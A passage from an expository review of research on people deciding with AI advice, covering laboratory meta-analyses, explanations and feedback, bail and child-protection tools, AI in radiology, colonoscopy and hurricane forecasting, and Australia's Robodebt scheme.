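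The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46, from 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, from −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier paper in which people got similar AI help on different tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

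The effect also depended on the kind of task. Combining people and AI lowered performance when people had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27). It seemed to raise performance when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 results and its confidence interval included zero. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

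Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, though researchers had put a great deal of effort into both. Either could still matter in some cases. "Explanation" here covers everything from coloured maps to paragraphs of text, and some kinds may have helped while others did harm, leaving an average near zero.

### Learning whether the advice was right

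In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants mostly could not have learned when to rely on the AI. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases, no practice, and no outcome feedback, so participants were not told the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback.

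| Results included | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the statistical model. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback and an apparent gain when they did. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a radiologist who sees each biopsy result could learn that the software is usually wrong when it marks a scar.

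The evidence for this is thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results in at most ten papers, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with otherwise identical people who didn't. Researchers who provide feedback may choose tasks that are easier to learn, which could produce the same pattern. Adding each factor from the original analysis in turn did not change the direction of the results, but this does not adjust for unrecorded differences.

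An experiment outside those 74 papers did vary feedback. Daehwan Ahn and colleagues reported in 2024 that feedback increased people's trust in an AI system more reliably than making the model interpretable did, but that neither had more than a modest effect on people's performance.

Berger and colleagues' conclusion also has to be reconciled with the experiments on aversion, where feedback led people to abandon the better forecaster. Participants in those experiments had to choose one forecaster for all the remaining predictions, so they could not use what they had learned to trust the model on some cases and themselves on others. They also had no explanations to help them tell the cases apart. Feedback may be useful mainly to people who can act on it case by case.

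### Making people think before they follow

Making people decide before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people to replace an ingredient in a meal to lower its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, generally did better at the task.

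The remedy of having people decide before they see the advice is also the standard way to measure reliance, so many experiments in this field already apply it to every participant. It doesn't guarantee that people will think hard about the advice. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by copying the AI, which was right in 11 of 15 cases (73.3%).

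To test whether people were reading the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of them. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, so they had little reason to read further. People generally spent nearly twice as long on their second decision when the AI disagreed with them, but they spent less than five seconds on it in 44.8% of all cases. An explanation can't prevent a mistake if the user barely reads it, particularly when the AI has made the same mistake.

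Telling people that a decision is important may not help either. Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from images of virtual creatures, with advice from a neural network that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group was told the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other was told it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but only with higher accuracy. The second group took longer over its decisions and accepted more wrong advice. The larger bonus gave them no reason to rely more on the network, since copying it every time would have been right 70% of the time, too low to earn any of that bonus.

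The study is small, and both groups gave the diagnoses the same median rating for importance, so participants may not have felt the difference in stakes. The estimates also don't support Johnson's conclusion that people in the high-stakes group accepted more wrong advice the longer they thought. In the low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time multiplied the odds of keeping a right answer by 3.09. The figure for the high-stakes group is 0.32 times that, or about 0.99, which means almost no relation between time and reliance. Thinking longer seems to have neither helped nor harmed that group.

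### Explanations that people can check

Effort is more useful when an explanation gives people something to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 using mazes and a simulated AI that suggested which exit was correct. Solving a large maze takes a long time, so people are tempted to accept the suggestion. A highlighted path makes checking much quicker, because people only have to see whether the path gets through. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy. They made little difference for easy mazes, which people could solve without help. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

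Many explanations of opaque models don't offer such a check. If a bank's software shows a clerk that Lucie's income counted for 0.2 and her late payments for 0.3, the clerk can't tell from those numbers whether she will repay. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people eight loan applications to accept or reject, with one of several kinds of explanation or none. Explanations that showed the importance of each feature, like the clerk's, did not make people more accurate than the other displays did. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the prediction (for example, that the AI would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been lower), improved overall accuracy, though people found them harder to understand.

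The improvement came with greater reliance on the AI when its prediction was right. Cau and Spano do not claim that these explanations made people better at rejecting wrong predictions. When the AI stated high confidence, people also relied on it more and found the task less demanding. This extra reliance would be useful if the stated confidence were calibrated, but dangerous otherwise. Unlike Buçinca and colleagues, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition.

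The best display also seems to depend on the task. Cohen and colleagues compared several displays on visual puzzles called Raven's matrices, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In their first experiment, 27 people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate.

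In a second experiment, the researchers chose ten puzzles for each display so that the AI was right on six. People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the displays. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities for each option. Differences among the displays in this rate were just short of significant (p = 0.055).

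The pattern changed with logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Eighty people, 20 for each display, answered ten questions, and the AI again answered six correctly.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
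| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Copying the AI would have given 60%, and only the group with the language model's explanations did better. A plausible reason is that readers can compare a written argument with the text of the question and notice a step that doesn't follow. Comparing a paragraph with a pattern of shapes is harder.

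The groups were small. The paper also prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so at least one of the two is probably a copying error. The experiment had no group that answered the law school questions without AI, so it can't show whether the other displays helped. Even with the best display, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

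### Sets of answers, and no answer

A system can also show its uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction sets, for example, are usually larger when the model is less certain. Jesse Cresswell and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were more accurate with such sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. The varying size itself seems to help, because people can tell from it which cases are hard.

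Prediction sets don't always help. In a 2024 experiment on labelling images, Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that sets were no better than simpler displays for easy images, and sometimes worse. People who can already identify what an image shows gain little from a list of possible labels. The sets did have an advantage for images unlike those the model had learned from.

Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez took the idea further by allowing people to choose only from the answers in the set. In a study of 2,751 participants, people did better under this restriction than when they could pick any answer. The restriction stops them from abandoning good advice, but it also guarantees an error whenever the right answer is missing from the set. A doctor with a patient like Professor Glotz, whose decisive fact is not in the data, would need to be able to choose an answer outside the set.

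A system can also withhold its advice, a feature engineers usually add to avoid giving bad advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether withholding some advice changes how people respond to the advice they do get. The 455 participants made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards and retirement savings. Each decision had two equally good options, and all the advice was sound. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would offer advice only when its input would be beneficial, and on two randomly chosen decisions it displayed "No advice available." Participants were not told whether their choices were right.

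On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option it recommended. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, the switching rate was 38.2% in the group that always got advice and 53.3% in the group whose AI had sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own views, and that occasionally getting no advice gives them a rest.

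More switching did not always mean better choices, because when a participant had already chosen one of the two good options, the AI recommended the other. On two earlier decisions, the AI had also recommended an alternative to people in the comparison group even when their first choice was good. The group's confident members may have become less receptive because of that unhelpful advice rather than because the AI never stayed silent. Since the advice was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether withholding some of it would make people better at rejecting the rest when it is wrong.

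### Advice in fluent prose

The quality of a language model's writing can affect how much people believe its answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' answers to multiple-choice questions generally overestimated how often those answers were right. Longer explanations increased people's confidence but not the answers' accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's confidence moved closer to the model's accuracy. An answer's tone can therefore match its reliability if the model's internal probabilities are well calibrated.

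In another experiment from 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give the reader something to check, like the path through the maze or the quotations that helped people check sentences in the Google DeepMind experiment.

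Training may not be enough to protect professionals from errors in AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the other half scored about 85%.

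The gap reflects both the damage from wrong advice and the lack of good advice, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases. A doctor who ignored every faulty recommendation would still have lacked that help on three of them. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a group of doctors who worked without ChatGPT.

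## Studies of predictions in use: courts, child protection, medicine and weather

The researchers who tested doctors in Pakistan knew the correct diagnosis for every case because they had prepared the cases. Researchers who study real decisions often don't have the correct answer, sometimes because the decision itself prevents them from learning it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

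### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court has outcomes only for the defendants its judges released, and judges don't choose whom to release at random. Engineers call the recorded outcome of a case its label, so this difficulty is known as the selective labels problem, after the paper of that name.

Court records may not show whether a program's risk estimates were right, because they don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a program gives each of 100 defendants a 40% chance of committing a crime before trial. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 (20%) commit one. If the judge could tell who was dangerous, perhaps 28 of the 40 people she kept in jail would have offended, for a total of 40 in 100, as predicted. If she couldn't, only about eight of those 40 would have offended, for a total of 20, and the program overstated the risk by a factor of two.

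Overrides are also hard to interpret, because a judge can override a score without claiming to predict better than the program. A judge who jails a man with a low score may think she can predict better because she has read that he threatened a witness, a fact the score leaves out. But she may instead care about something the program doesn't predict, such as whether the witness feels safe, or she may accept the predicted risk but tolerate less of it than the people who set the program's cut-off.

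Random assignment of judges solves part of the problem. Many courts assign cases in rotation, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and the strict judge releases 80. A researcher can remove the ten with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90 and count the crimes the other 80 committed, which is possible because all 80 were released. If the strict judge's 80 committed more crimes, using the program to choose the extra ten for jail would have worked better than her judgement.

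### Judges and their overrides

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that using a machine-learning model to choose which defendants to release would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number released, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. No judge saw the predictions, so these figures assume a court that always followed the model.

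Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. A program there adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of past convictions, and it recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to jail someone and 12% of the recommendations to release.

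To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the program would release the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the program only because she wants fewer people in jail will do exactly as well as the program in this comparison, so any difference must come from which defendants she released. Some of the low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the records of other judges who had released nearly everyone with such scores. Without random assignment to support that estimate, the data would have fit anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the program.

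About six of the 62 judges (10%) improved on the program by overriding it, and the other 90% did not. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six who improved on the program, so the city could not reserve the right to override for them.

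The more accurate judges overrode the program about as often as the others and had about as many years of experience, but they seem to have used different facts. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Opacity can't explain the judges' mistakes, because the court had trained them on the scoring system and every report listed the factors behind the score.

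A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which predicts misconduct from a defendant's age and criminal history. A formula turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature, without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. The judge received the PSA in about half of them, chosen at random. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation behind the PSA, helped fund the trial.

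Randomising the tool allows a neat solution to the selective labels problem. Let F be the share of all cases in which the judge releases someone on a signature who then offends, and B the share in which the judge requires cash bail. Let π be the share of all defendants who would offend if released on a signature, which nobody knows. Since F of them got a signature, the other π − F got cash bail. The rest of the cash bail, B − (π − F), was needless. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

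error rate = F + B − (π − F) = 2F + B − π.

Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the PSA, so π is the same in both groups on average and cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Researchers can therefore tell whether the PSA changed the error rate without knowing the rate itself.

Seeing the PSA's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it, so the tool had some influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated limits on how well the PSA would have done alone, and concluded that it would have made more mistakes than the judge, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

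The two studies can both be right. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The error rate counts a needless bail as heavily as a missed offence. If most defendants would behave well, a harsher policy therefore makes more mistakes, even when it ranks people accurately. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. Perhaps the PSA also ranks defendants well but the formula's cut-off is too strict. If so, Dane County could keep the scores and change the recommendation.

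*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that predictive tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a program has helped them by giving each report a score from 1 to 20. The score comes from county records and predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

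For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so the screeners saw wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, then at Carnegie Mellon University, later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. In a 2020 paper, they reported that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

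The screeners could judge a case without noticing that the software was broken, because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves. This gave them some of the same facts that the program had garbled. A judge in a bail hearing or a radiologist with a marked mammogram may have less information to check the machine's output against. Even the correct score is only a prediction of removal from home, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the screeners were right about the child.

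Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. Following the program alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to nine points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the program's weaknesses.

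These studies describe what people did with a tool, but not whether children were safer. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested the effect on children's safety in Colorado, where teams of workers discuss each report before deciding whether to investigate. For randomly chosen reports, the team could see a risk score. In the 2022 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries by about a third. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, so selective labels don't bias the result. Such injuries are rare, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

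The teams did not achieve this by following the scores more closely. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of the family's past and left them more time for the details of the new allegation. If so, the prediction helped by changing what the teams focused on, and an experiment that measured only how far people move towards advice would not detect that benefit.

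### Radiologists with predictions and a trial in Sweden

Radiologists may lose much of the value of a good prediction because they combine it badly with their own opinion. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed professional radiologists chest X-rays of real patients, and varied whether they also saw the patient's history and an AI model's probabilities. Diagnoses improved when the radiologists saw the history, but not consistently when they saw the probabilities. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

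The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they wrongly treated the two as independent. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray makes a radiologist think the odds of pneumonia are four times higher, and the AI's output also raises them fourfold. She should multiply the odds by 16 if the AI used separate evidence, but by little more than four if it reacted to the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

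MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read images that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read images that it scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Radiologists at Lund University led the trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* lists the Swedish Cancer Society, the regional cancer centres and the Swedish government as funders.

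The early results showed that AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% less reading, but not whether the software was missing dangerous tumours. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues (2026) addressed this in the final results, published in The Lancet, by counting interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, which is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it succeeded.

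Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, counting all those found at screening or in the following two years. The difference is real, but most of the extra cancers found with AI would not have shown themselves within two years. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer interval cancers (those found between screenings) followed. Some of the extra cancers may be dangerous tumours that doctors caught early, and others may be growths that would never have harmed anyone. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish them.

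The trial measured the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of sorting the images from the effect of the marks. A hospital that uses the marks but still has two radiologists read every image can't assume it will get the same result.

### Skill after the machine is switched off

People can correct an AI system only if they keep the skill to do so. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video and draw a box around a suspected growth. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system at the end of 2021. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma when working without the system.

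In the three months before they started using the system, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The researchers attribute the drop to doctors getting used to the boxes and searching less carefully without them.

The drop is large enough to worry about, but doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, the centres were busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period if those with AI are included. Examinations with AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all, this suggests either that the doctors had become considerably worse very quickly or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. A trial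 that gave AI to only some doctors, then tested them all without it, could distinguish these explanations.

A 2025 study in Nairobi suggests a different design might teach people instead. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, built an assistant on an OpenAI language model that checks what clinicians enter in a patient's record. It runs in the background and interrupts with a red warning only when it detects a serious problem. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, so both had an interest in the result. The study compared clinicians who had the assistant with colleagues who did not, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

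Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These clinicians' first entries also triggered fewer red warnings as the study went on. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or only to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better did not differ clearly between the two groups, so the study is stronger evidence of better records and decisions than of better health.

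The Kenyan clinicians had to form an opinion before the assistant commented, while the Polish doctors saw the boxes as they searched. This fits the laboratory finding that people rely less on wrong advice when they must decide first. But the studies differ in so many other ways that order alone can't explain the contrast.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters have an advantage over judges and doctors, because acting on a forecast doesn't change the weather. A storm takes the same path whether or not families leave the coast, so there are no selective labels and forecasters can score every prediction.

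The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, covering up to five days. Traditional computer models start with the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations of physics to predict how it will change. A newer model, which Google DeepMind developed with the centre and scientists at Colorado State University, instead applies patterns it learned from past weather. James Franklin, a former head of the centre's forecasting branch, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find relationships too subtle for a person to extract.

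In 2025, the centre's forecasters used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the centre's official check on that season's forecasts, compares the storms' predicted positions with their actual ones. The table gives the average distance between the two in nautical miles. The official forecast is the one the human forecasters issued, and the GFS is a traditional American physics-based model.

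| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: GFS | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 221.3 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 119.0 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |

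DeepMind's error was 16% smaller than the official forecast's two days ahead in the Atlantic, but the official forecast was slightly better five days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model was clearly better at the longer ranges. The forecasters did better on wind speed, beating the model at every range in the eastern Pacific and roughly matching it for much of the Atlantic forecast period. The results cover a small set of storms, and the model missed the first two in the Atlantic and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart also tend to have similar errors, so one season provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

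The model seems to have predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast again in 2026. This is based on unofficial figures up to 6 September that Franklin shared with Local 10 (*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

The forecasters could see the model's output and use it, so this doesn't compare people and a machine working separately. The forecasters also valued consistency from one forecast to the next, which the distances don't measure. People can't plan an evacuation if the predicted landfall jumps from one city to another every six hours, so forecasters may wait to make a correction even though waiting can make a forecast less accurate. A judge's override may similarly serve a purpose that her critics don't measure.

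The centre also has a way to allow for difficult cases. It compares each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only the typical behaviour of past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts of wind speed two days ahead had an error of 13.7 knots, 37% above the average of the previous five years, but their skill relative to a baseline forecast rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. Several storms strengthened unusually fast, which raised the baseline's error by 40%, to 23.1 knots. A hospital that compared its doctors' error rates before and after buying an AI system would need a similar baseline to know whether its patients had become harder to diagnose.

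The public sees the uncertainty as a cone on a map. For each forecast range, the centre draws a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of its errors from the past five years, and the cone joins the circles. The 2026 circle for Atlantic forecasts two days ahead has a radius of 62 nautical miles. Like a conformal prediction set, the cone is based on past errors rather than on an explanation of the forecast.

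Forecasters still want to know why a model produced its answer, and in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says researchers are working to help them understand this. Meanwhile, the National Hurricane Center tested the models before using them and let its forecasters learn where each one did well. Hogsett says the AI models identified very early the likely track and strength of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, but that traditional models did better in other cases. In earlier years the official forecast surpassed any individual model, as Hogsett says it does, but the center's own figures for 2025 show that at least one model did better on storm tracks at most lead times.

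### Feedback, private information and the power to override

| Field | When people learn the outcome | What the person may know and the system lacks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Within five days, for every forecast | Results from many other models | Forecasters |
| Breast screening | At once from a biopsy, or up to two years later | Symptoms the woman reports | The score sets the number of readers; radiologists decide on recall |
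| Bail | Before trial, but only for people released | Details of the charge, mental health, money | The judge, for any reason |
| Child protection | Sometimes never, because harm can stay hidden | What the caller said | Screeners, with a supervisor's approval for some overrides |

Hurricane forecasters receive the best feedback and seem to use an opaque model well. They kept using it after seeing it make errors, perhaps because, unlike the volunteers in the aversion experiments, they can rely on it for the track and trust their own judgement more about the wind. This supports the suggestion by Berger and colleagues that people need to see outcomes to learn when to rely on AI. It doesn't prove it, because bail decisions also differ from weather forecasts in involving a defendant who might hide something.

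Judges get feedback that is both slow and one-sided. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone she released has committed a violent crime, but she never finds out whether someone she jailed would have behaved well. Experience can therefore make her harsher without making her more accurate, which may be why the better judges in the city Angelova studied had served no longer than the others.

Average results from courts agree fairly well with laboratory results. In pooled experiments, people with AI did worse than AI alone when the AI alone outperformed people alone. Most judges likewise did worse than the program when they overrode it. The results for the Allegheny screeners are harder to reconcile with the experiment in which clinicians followed biased predictions. The screeners had their own information about each family, which may help explain the difference. But private information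 isn't enough by itself, because the less accurate judges also had facts that the program lacked, and using those facts made their decisions worse.

Recommendations can also sway judges who are formally free to override them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which Kentucky bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a decision may have for the judge. If a released defendant offends, the judge can share the blame only if the program recommended release.

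Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

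## Who answers for acting on a prediction

Albright suggests that a judge who follows a program's recommendation can share the blame with it. But nobody can dismiss, sue or cross-examine a program, so some person or institution still has to answer for the decision. Detailed records of two government failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, show who could have questioned an automated result and what happened when they did.

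### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought people had received in error. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, published its report in July 2023.

The scheme used no machine learning. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a computer compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. The first three years of records contained 866,857 possible overpayments. If someone didn't explain the difference online, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and charged them for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit they had received.

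Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $13,000 for the whole year, which averages $500 a fortnight. If, under a made-up rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she seems to have received $200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. The system bills her for $2,600, although she owes nothing, because the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

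Anyone who knew the method could have found this fault with simple arithmetic. The scheme was opaque to outsiders because officials kept the method hidden. According to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might be inconsistent with the law, for which their department was responsible. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Officials responded to the legal objection by deleting the references to averaging from the proposal, and they told the cabinet committee that how income was assessed would not change.

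Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted people and their employers before claiming a debt. Robodebt was meant to make that work unnecessary, and it left recipients to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. A pilot in 2015 showed that about 60% of people didn't respond, so the system would have to average their income. Staff drafted a brief about the pilot for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised her concerns with her supervisor in 2016 and wrote to the department head in January 2017. The Commission found that the department head failed to engage with what Taylor told her. Another worker reported that staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied.

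In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that an average was not enough evidence of a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the manager responsible for appeals told the Robodebt Royal Commission she had not read the ruling, and that her branch could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The number of decisions does little to explain why she had not read this one, because she included it in a list of cases she sent to the department's chief lawyer in May 2017. The Commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, according to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

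When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the 2014 legal advice, Social Services first withheld it, then supplied it with an explanation that the Commission called dishonest. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited his report to defend the scheme. In 2018 Social Services paid an outside law firm for advice on averaging but left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, two months after its own Solicitor-General had advised against the practice. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off another $1.75 billion. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme.

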